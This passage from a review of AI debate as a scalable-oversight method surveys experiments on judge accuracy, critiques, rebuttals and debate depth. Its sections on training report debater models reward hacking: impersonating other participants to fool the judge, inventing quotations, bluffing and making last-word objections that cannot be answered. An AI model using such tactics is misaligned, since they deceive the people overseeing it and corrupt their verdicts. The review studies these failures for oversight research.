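If extra text doesn't help, it may be better to use the reading time for more judges. Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six people on the same question and gave more weight to confident verdicts. This raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. In Carro and colleagues' study, the accuracy of confidence-weighted votes by groups of people rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With language models as judges, however, going from three to seven brought no significant improvement.

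*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared debate with a cooperative format. The experiment used difficult questions from science and other specialist fields, keeping 620 on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. Both formats allowed up to five turns, and in each turn both models wrote after reading what the other had written in the previous turn.

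In the debate, each model had to defend its original answer for all five turns. In the cooperative format, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. The exchange ended as soon as they agreed. Two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges.

| Format | Length | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | none | 19.6% |
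| Debate | five turns | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't see each other's arguments | five turns each | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | up to five turns | 62.1% |

The judges did almost eight points better when the two models wrote separately than when they answered each other for the same number of turns. The gap was largest on the hardest set of questions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the effort of following a long exchange may outweigh its benefits on those questions.

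Cooperation often produced much shorter exchanges. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the two pairs often did so within two turns. But the judge then had little left to decide, and accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always picking the more accurate model of each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly better than cooperation. The format also relies on both models honestly looking for the truth. For one of the pairs, Jiang and colleagues also tested stronger judges, who did about three points better with debate than with cooperation.

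All these formats end with a judge's decision. People also use "debate" for group discussions in which several models exchange answers and then take a majority vote.

### Why longer debates didn't help

One explanation is that weak judges cannot weigh up the arguments as a debate grows, to which Khan and colleagues attribute the drop in GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals made the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more willing to accept answers but no better at telling which ones were right. They changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the answer to accepting it. Wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of all cases and wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%, so overall accuracy barely changed.

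Rebuttals led this judge to do more of its own checking. The share of reviewed correct verdicts that included such a check rose from 25% to 53%. But the checks were often faulty, so the extra checking didn't improve its verdicts.

A stronger judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had similar trouble. After rebuttals, its scores were slightly lower, and it sometimes rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed. Elasky and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found that the judge tended to invent its own counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. The original prompt included instructions to be sceptical and to work through an example before deciding. With a simpler prompt, the judge scored the same with and without rebuttals, so the original instructions may have caused the drop.

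Another possibility is that the side with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive in later rounds. Khan and colleagues infer this because extra rounds didn't improve accuracy, but when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate the debaters' drafts, the wrong side's arguments were rated less convincing in later rounds and the right side's more convincing. If the wrong side does become more persuasive, this may mainly affect weaker judges.

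The judge's prior beliefs also matter. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic before it read a debate. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Reading both sides seems to have moved this judge slightly further towards what it already believed, though they didn't test whether more rounds would strengthen the effect.

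Debaters may also run out of useful things to say. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that people had judged wrongly. The debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them and hadn't properly answered the opponent in 26%. Debaters often repeated a quotation from an earlier round instead of finding a new one.

In many of these cases the story still contained an unused passage that would have proved the right answer or refuted the opponent. Similarly, in 46% of the wrong verdicts in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Another round helps such a debater only if they use it to find what they missed. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training might teach models to use later rounds to answer their opponents more effectively.

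## Experiments that trained models with one, two or three messages

A message can matter in training even if it hardly ever changes a verdict. Suppose a model can answer a problem with either a careful, correct solution or a polished but wrong one, and the judge accepts them at these rates:

| Solution | Accepted without a critique | Accepted after a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 80% | 75% |
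| Polished but wrong | 90% | 40% |

If the reward is the chance of acceptance, training favours the wrong solution without a critic and the correct solution with one. Once the model has learned to write correct solutions, critiques only lower their chance of acceptance from 80% to 75%. Anyone who compared verdicts with and without critiques at that point would think critiques were useless or slightly harmful. But if the developers dropped the critic and kept training, the wrong solution would get the higher reward again.

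Rebuttals could still matter in training, although Elasky and colleagues found that they left most verdicts unchanged. In the vacation debate, Bob's reply changes nothing once Alice has named the best destination, but she names it because he would otherwise name a better one than hers.

### One turn or two

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained Llama3-8B, a small model, to debate questions about QuALITY stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't see the stories. Each debater gave two speeches, both at the same time as its opponent's. During training, the model wrote two versions of a speech, and the debate continued from each. The model then learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

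Training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, although it rewarded the debaters for winning rather than for informing the judge. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants for comparison. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time with side-by-side speeches from two consultants, one arguing for each answer.

They also trained models for debates with only one speech per side. The judge was just as accurate after one turn as after two. A one-turn debate has the same format as a pair of consultants' speeches, since neither side has seen the other's argument. At the start of training, the judge did equally well with both. In the second half of training, it did better with the models that had trained as debaters, and the difference was significant for all but the final version of the consultants.

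Since the judge saw the same format in both cases, the advantage must have come from training. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim is less convincing next to a well-supported one, so debaters have more reason to provide evidence. In the two-turn experiment, training nearly doubled the amount of text the debaters quoted from the stories. The consultants quoted less after training, and 98% of the quoted text in their second speeches was repeated from their first.

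Each debater in this experiment defended an assigned answer, so the results show that training made the arguments more useful, but not that it made the model's own answers more accurate.

### Adding one message at a time

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate improves the answers themselves. In format A, Alice solves a mathematics problem and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. Format AB adds a critique by Bob, and ABA adds a rebuttal by Alice. The judge always rules on her original answer, so she can defend it in the rebuttal but not replace it.

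A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the test problems, which are similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The debater starts out solving slightly fewer but soon overtakes the judge. Correct answers serve only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that uses them as the reward.

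In ABA, the training algorithm picks one of the three messages at random and generates everything before it once. It then generates several versions of the chosen message, runs each debate to a verdict and makes the versions that won more of the judge's votes more likely. When the chosen message is Alice's solution, its reward depends on how the judge sees it after Bob's critique and her rebuttal, so a persuasive mistake is rewarded only if it still convinces the judge at that point.

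| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution (A) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique (AB) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap between format A and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that AB has the higher peak, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

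They consider what happened after the peak more important. Under A, Alice's accuracy fell as training continued, while under AB it stayed near its highest level. Developers with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but then they wouldn't need a judge. Many tasks have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that should write maintainable code, not just code that passes tests.

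### How Alice fooled the judge

Under A, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues tracked it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts are always right and 0 if they are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones is right 87% of the time and has a coefficient of 0.69. A judge that accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones is right 72% of the time, but its coefficient is 0.20 because it accepts almost every answer. The coefficient fell steadily during training under A but stayed stable for much longer under AB.

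In one of the problems, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a pile, in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. How many typing orders are possible after lunch? Alice answered 2⁷ = 128 because she assumed that letter 9 always comes next, so that only the set of remaining letters from 1 to 7 could vary.

The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain to be typed, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which gives 704 orders. Alice's solution also contained made-up comments from the other participants, including "Bob can't find flaws," and the judge accepted her answer.

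About 90% of Alice's solutions contained such impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Alice didn't develop this habit under AB, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, she proved that a sum was at least about 3.62 and then assumed it could equal that bound. Bob pointed out that no positive numbers give that value, which he could do without solving the problem himself. The judge checked his claim and rejected her answer.

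Bob also learned to quibble, such as over whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. His standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he received more reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer, and late in training he rarely conceded.

### When the rebuttal helped

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, ABA showed no advantage over AB because the critique alone kept the judge's verdicts reliable. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself.

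With the weakened judge, ABA did best, followed by AB and then A, both in how well the verdicts held up and in Alice's accuracy. Alice was nearly as accurate under ABA with this judge as under AB with the standard judge, and the verdicts deteriorated at a similar rate, although they started from a lower level with the weakened judge. The third message therefore made up for part of the judge's weakness.

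Alice's rebuttal doesn't seem to have made Bob more honest. He mostly bluffed under AB, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and his critiques under ABA were similar. Alice replied with capital letters, bold type and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics under ABA, and her solutions improved. A likely explanation is that the rebuttal stopped some of Bob's bluffs from depriving correct solutions of their reward.

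In one ABA debate, Bob told the judge to look closely at Alice's calculus but didn't name an error. Alice replied that her derivative was standard and correct, and the judge correctly accepted her answer. A single exchange like this doesn't show what the judge would have decided without her reply.

The judge can also become less accurate without Alice's answers getting worse. In another test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. Alice learned to ignore her instructions and solve the problems, while Bob kept inventing errors and often fooled the judge. The verdicts were less accurate than in ordinary AB training, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same.

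### When the critic fools the judge

These results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. They then penalised critiques and rebuttals that went over a word limit. At the highest limit, 150 words, Bob still became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them, but note that a short limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

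A concurrent experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic ran into this problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. In a version with four messages, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and wrong in the final message, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

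Accuracy can rise despite this because training depends on the difference in reward between good and bad solutions. Suppose that harsh criticism makes the judge accept only 30% of correct solutions, down from 90%, and 10% of wrong ones, down from 70%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but their acceptance rate is still 20 percentage points higher than that of wrong ones. If the criticism became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, this difference would disappear.

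The two experiments differ in their problems as well as in the order of speaking. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why that experiment limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems in their own experiment left more room for improvement in both solving and criticising.

Another experiment tested whether Bob could learn to help the judge if his reward depended on correct answers. He became reasonably good at classifying Alice's solutions as correct or incorrect, but when he had to convince the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. This suggests that Bob could often identify the right verdict without being able to get the judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict.

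### Selecting answers instead of training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same three formats without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model then read the exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

The group then imitated training by selecting solutions with high scores. Best-of-ten selection draws ten times from the 50 solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. In general, the solution ranked r out of N, counting from the lowest score, has a probability of (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ of selection after n draws. Here, the top solution has an 18% chance, compared with 2% for a single draw. For critiques, selection favours those that result in the lowest score for the solution.

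The 28 questions covered programming, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made accuracy worse. Adding a critique prevented this drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate raised accuracy more than letting the solver think for longer did, but on the Lean proofs longer thinking worked better.

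Choosing stronger critiques or rebuttals made almost no difference on average, but it helped on some programming problems, where the better critiques contained a numerical counterexample. One solution gave the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M.

For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also had 6 for this case and reported no error in it, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique had 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, so the stronger critique correctly concluded that the formula was wrong, despite an arithmetic error.

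In a follow-up comment on the results, one researcher noted that extra critiques can help by supplying a stronger attack or by making the judge's score less noisy through averaging. Averaging had a large effect, while stronger attacks mattered little except on programming problems with rebuttals. Even the format with ordinary critiques averaged over all 50 critiques in the pool. Kenton and colleagues generated only one critique for each version of Alice's solution, so their training had no such averaging.

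The two groups also disagree about whether the critic has to improve. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was usually enough. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, training against a critic that didn't learn was no better than format A, and sometimes worse. One possible reason is that Arcadia Alignment's method selects solutions separately for each question, so it can't develop tricks that work across questions, such as impersonating the judge. Alice can learn such tricks in a long training run, and a fixed critic can't learn to counter them.

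## What the levels imply for short experimental debates

We can place the formats from the experiments on the theory's scale by counting alternations. The table assumes that Alice always argues for yes.

| Format | Alternations | Nearest class | Why the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 1 | NP | The judge may ask questions |
| Answer and critique | 2 | Σ2 | Alice usually chooses which answer to defend |
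| Answer, critique and rebuttal | 3 | Σ3 | Alice usually chooses which answer to defend |
| One simultaneous statement each | simultaneous speech | S2, inside both Σ2 and Π2 | Some debates have no unbeatable statement |
| Three simultaneous rounds | simultaneous speech | at least level 3, at most level 6 | The two limits are far apart |

If Alice chooses her own answer, n alternations cover only the questions in both Σn and Πn.

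In a consultancy, no opponent replies to the consultant, so any number of speeches counts as one alternation. Some experiments let the judge ask questions between speeches. If the consultant can predict the questions, this changes nothing, because she could answer them in advance. Unpredictable questions can matter a great deal, since Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a judge who asks a single consultant polynomially many random questions can settle every problem in PSPACE.

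The table shows the most an ideal judge could get out of each format, but real debaters may waste their turns. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates from 2019 in which people argued about physics in free text. In one, the honest debater asked whether a melting iceberg of uneven density would still leave the water level unchanged. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what the question meant and adding a new one. Debaters often repeated the most convincing part of their case instead of narrowing the dispute. Six messages like these might contain only one or two moves that advance the argument.

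### The case against short experiments

Someone who knows the theory might argue as follows:

1. A debate with n alternations can settle only questions in level n.
2. Experiments have used only a few alternations.
3. The promise of debate rests on reaching PSPACE.
4. The experiments therefore haven't tested that promise.

A fixed number of alternations confines an ordinary debate to one level, but the levels classify infinite families of questions, and a benchmark is finite. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems. A judge who had stored one bit for each proposed program, recording whether it was right, could give all 976 verdicts without hearing a debate.

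*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) illustrates such lookup tables with multiplication. Someone who had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers would no longer need to calculate them. The paper also cites Aaronson's point that even a table of replies to every conversation up to a fixed length would be finite, though too large to fit in the observable universe. Any finite set of questions is therefore in P. A level describes how many alternations are enough as questions get longer, so we need questions of several sizes to measure it.

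The experiments have been short, mostly with one to six exchanges, but even a short debate can reach a fairly high level. The six simultaneous rounds that Khan and colleagues tested reach at least level six, while the catalogue by Schaefer and Umans lists only eight natural problems at level three. Games such as Hex, however, need a number of alternations that grows with the size of the question.

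Debate has promise even with too few rounds to reach PSPACE. If the levels differ, two messages can settle questions that a single advocate can't always prove in writing, such as whether a circuit has a smaller equivalent. Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, also applies from the first reply.

Two messages can be even more useful in practice than the complexity classes suggest. When Bob points to the wrong step in a million-step computation, a person with ten minutes can check that step but not the whole computation. The theory doesn't account for this benefit because its judge has time to run all million steps alone.

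Short experiments can therefore test much of what debate is supposed to do. They don't cover disputes where the full record is too long to write and each reply depends on the one before. In those disputes, the honest side may have to find the right reply ten or twenty times in a row.

### How to read a flat curve

Many test questions depend on one quotation or one wrong step, such as a program's failure on a particular input. For these, the theory predicts that accuracy will rise after Bob's critique and then stay flat. Elasky and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the pairings where debate helped.

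A researcher who expects ten-round debates to work on harder questions would predict a flat curve on these tasks, and so would a researcher who doesn't. Seeing a flat curve therefore gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

Comparing studies doesn't solve this problem, because their debates differ in more than length. Debate helped judges in a study by Michael and colleagues after it had failed to help judges in an earlier study by Parrish and colleagues. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Michael and colleagues gave three reasons for this. In the later study, debates ran until the judge chose to stop, judges couldn't read any of the story, and judges could question the debaters. Any of these could explain the difference.

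A falling accuracy curve is more informative, because an ideal judge would ignore a useless message. When GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate after two rounds, the cause was therefore the judge or the debaters, not the level. This is some evidence against long debates before weak judges, since a judge that is confused by a third round on a question that one quotation can settle will probably also be confused by ten rounds on a harder one.

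Flat curves also don't show that extra rounds are useless. Barnes and colleagues looked for physics questions that had no simple, decisive argument. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube with a large air bubble melts while floating in water. An answer has to combine several steps, and an opponent can dispute each one.

A third message seems useful in some training setups. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, a rebuttal partly made up for a judge's weakness. Li and colleagues point out that large-scale training for mathematics has used a similar format, in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique.

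### When the debate stops too early

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a warranty covers a laptop's failed battery.

1. Alice says that the laptop is 20 months old and the warranty lasts 24 months.
2. Bob says that clause 5 excludes batteries after 12 months.
3. Alice says that clause 9 overrides clause 5 for recalled batteries, and the manufacturer has recalled this model.
4. Bob says that the recall applies only to serial numbers below 50,000, and this battery's number is 61,204.

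The judge can read the number on the battery, and there are no further exceptions, so the warranty doesn't cover it. The verdict changes with every message. A judge who stops after two messages reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, because clause 9 could have overridden clause 5.

Now suppose that half of the batteries in an experiment have serial numbers below 50,000, so the warranty covers them. Bob has no valid fourth message in those cases. If the judge always believes the latest valid objection, accuracy changes like this:

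| Messages heard | Judge's verdict | Low serial number | High serial number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | covered | right | wrong | 50% |
| 2 | not covered | wrong | right | 50% |
| 3 | covered | right | wrong | 50% |
| 4 | depends on the serial number | right | right | 100% |

If an experiment stopped at three messages, accuracy would stay at 50% throughout, and the researchers might conclude that longer debates don't help, even though a fourth message would have raised accuracy to 100%.

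Chess programs have a similar weakness. A program that looks only one move ahead may take a defended pawn with its queen. It counts the pawn as a gain because the recapture lies just beyond its search. Programmers call this the horizon effect and reduce it by searching further when a position is unstable, for example when a capture is available. When a debate stops early, the judge similarly has to estimate how the rest of the argument would have gone.

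Irving and colleagues suggest a similar check for debates, asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If, at the end, each new statement still changes the judge's mind, the debate isn't working. In the warranty experiment, every verdict would flip after the second message and again after the third, even though average accuracy stayed at 50%.

This check also helps interpret the flat curves from Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals changed almost no verdicts in the pairings where debate helped, so flips in opposite directions can't have cancelled out and hidden a large effect. Stable verdicts can still be wrong if neither debater has found the decisive objection or if answering a misleading point takes several messages.

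Researchers also have to decide what a judge should do when time runs out. In 2020, Christiano proposed that the judge make a best guess if no messages are left. If N messages remain and neither side challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could defend every statement in a debate of N more messages. An unchallenged claim therefore counts for more when many messages were left to challenge it. Christiano added that in a very short debate, "I don't know but I suspect X" is often a better answer than "definitely X".

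Debaters who know how many rounds there will be may exploit the limit. *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) points out that they can make any plausible claim in the last message without fear of a reply. In the message before that, they can make any claim that the opponent can't refute in one reply, and so on. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that there would be three rounds and forbade them to concede, so both debaters knew that nobody would answer their third speech.

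One remedy that abramdemski suggested is to end debates at random, with the same chance of stopping after every message. If that chance is 25%, the average debate has four messages, and a debater always faces a 75% chance of a reply, which discourages reckless final claims. But random endings also leave more disputes unfinished. Only 42% of debates reach a fourth message, so most debates about the warranty would end too early.

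### An experiment that could measure depth

No study appears to have varied the number of rounds on tasks whose depth the researchers knew and controlled, so the design below is a proposal. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested a related experiment, testing how people's bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three. With ordinary questions, however, we don't know how many steps each one needs.

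The closest result comes from *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, people's average accuracy was 66.3% when they answered directly, 82.5% when they critiqued answers and 90.6% when they critiqued the critiques. Majority voting with comparable effort reached 81.8% using answers and 86.6% using critiques, which means much of the gain came from extra work. The study didn't control how many layers of critique each question needed.

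Ought (2020) controlled the depth of its arguments, but its trees of claims had at most two levels, and each participant saw only one step of a debate.

Quantified formulas are a natural choice for tasks with a known depth because each block of variables adds one alternation. If the formula is a list of brackets that must all be true, Alice should have the last block. A final block for Bob would add no real depth, since the judge can easily check whether his choices could make any single bracket false. When Alice has the last block, the number of alternations is always odd.

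Chess puzzles follow the same pattern. If White can force checkmate in k moves, White makes k moves and Black makes k − 1 replies, which makes 2k − 1 alternations. Debating a mate in one, two or three moves therefore takes one, three or five messages, respectively. A third set of tasks could use invented contracts that, like the warranty, have exceptions to exceptions, because these are closer to ordinary arguments.

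Every debate could have the same total length, such as 600 words, split into one message of 600 words, three of 200 or five of 120. Otherwise, debates with more messages would also give the judge more information, as longer debates did in the game with handwritten digits.

The 600-word limit also stops Alice from listing a reply to everything Bob might do, as long as he sets enough variables. Ten variables give him 1,024 options. She might still save a message by giving a short rule, such as "give b the same value as c", so the researchers would need formulas without an obvious pattern of this kind. The contracts likewise need many possible exceptions, because otherwise Bob could deal with the recall in his first message.

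Longer formulas take more work to read, which could hide the benefit of extra rounds. *Hive is PSPACE-Hard* (2025) describes a version of the formula game that avoids this by adding two turns at the end, so the final check is the same size however long the formula is. Bob names a bracket, Alice names one item in it, and she wins if that item is true.

When a and c are true and b is false, the second bracket of the earlier formula, (a OR c) AND (b OR NOT c) AND (NOT a OR NOT b), is false, so Bob names it. Alice can then choose only b or NOT c, and both are false. The judge checks one item however long the formula is. A debate should include these two turns in addition to the messages that set the variables, and reserve a few words for them.

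Experiments need judges and debaters of known ability. The judge must not be able to solve the deeper problems alone, so it shouldn't have access to a program that can. *QMFOL* (2026) shows how to generate logic problems of adjustable difficulty, which researchers can use to find a suitable model. On its 2,880 problems, GPT-5.4 was right 60.3% of the time with reasoning turned off. The depth of a logic problem may differ from its number of alternations, because an opponent may have no choices to make in a long chain of deductions.

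*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that ordinary human feedback can handle tasks that are too simple, while current systems can't get started on tasks that are too complex. A task generator with adjustable depth would let researchers create tasks across the range between these extremes.

At first, a chess engine or a formula solver could choose the debaters' moves. The winning side would then never make a mistake, and any wrong verdict in a complete debate would come from the judge's error. Language models could replace them in a second stage.

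If yes and no are equally common and an unfinished debate gives no clue to the result, the theory predicts this pattern for a judge who makes no errors in the final check:

| Blocks in the formula | Chess puzzle | 1 message | 3 messages | 5 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mate in one | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | mate in two | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | mate in three | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real judges would do worse, but their accuracy should still jump when the number of messages matches the question's depth. The shallow questions in the top row serve as a control. If accuracy on them also rose with the number of messages, something other than depth would be responsible.

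If accuracy on five-block formulas stayed near 50% after five messages from perfect debaters, the judge would be unable to use the debate. If accuracy jumped with perfect debaters but not with language models, the language models would be debating poorly, perhaps because they couldn't find the right replies. If one message were enough for deep formulas, the tasks would contain a shortcut.

We can't learn from these tasks how deep real disputes are, such as disputes about a research plan or a large change to a program. Researchers could estimate this by letting such debates run until one side has nothing to add and recording the last message that changes the verdict.
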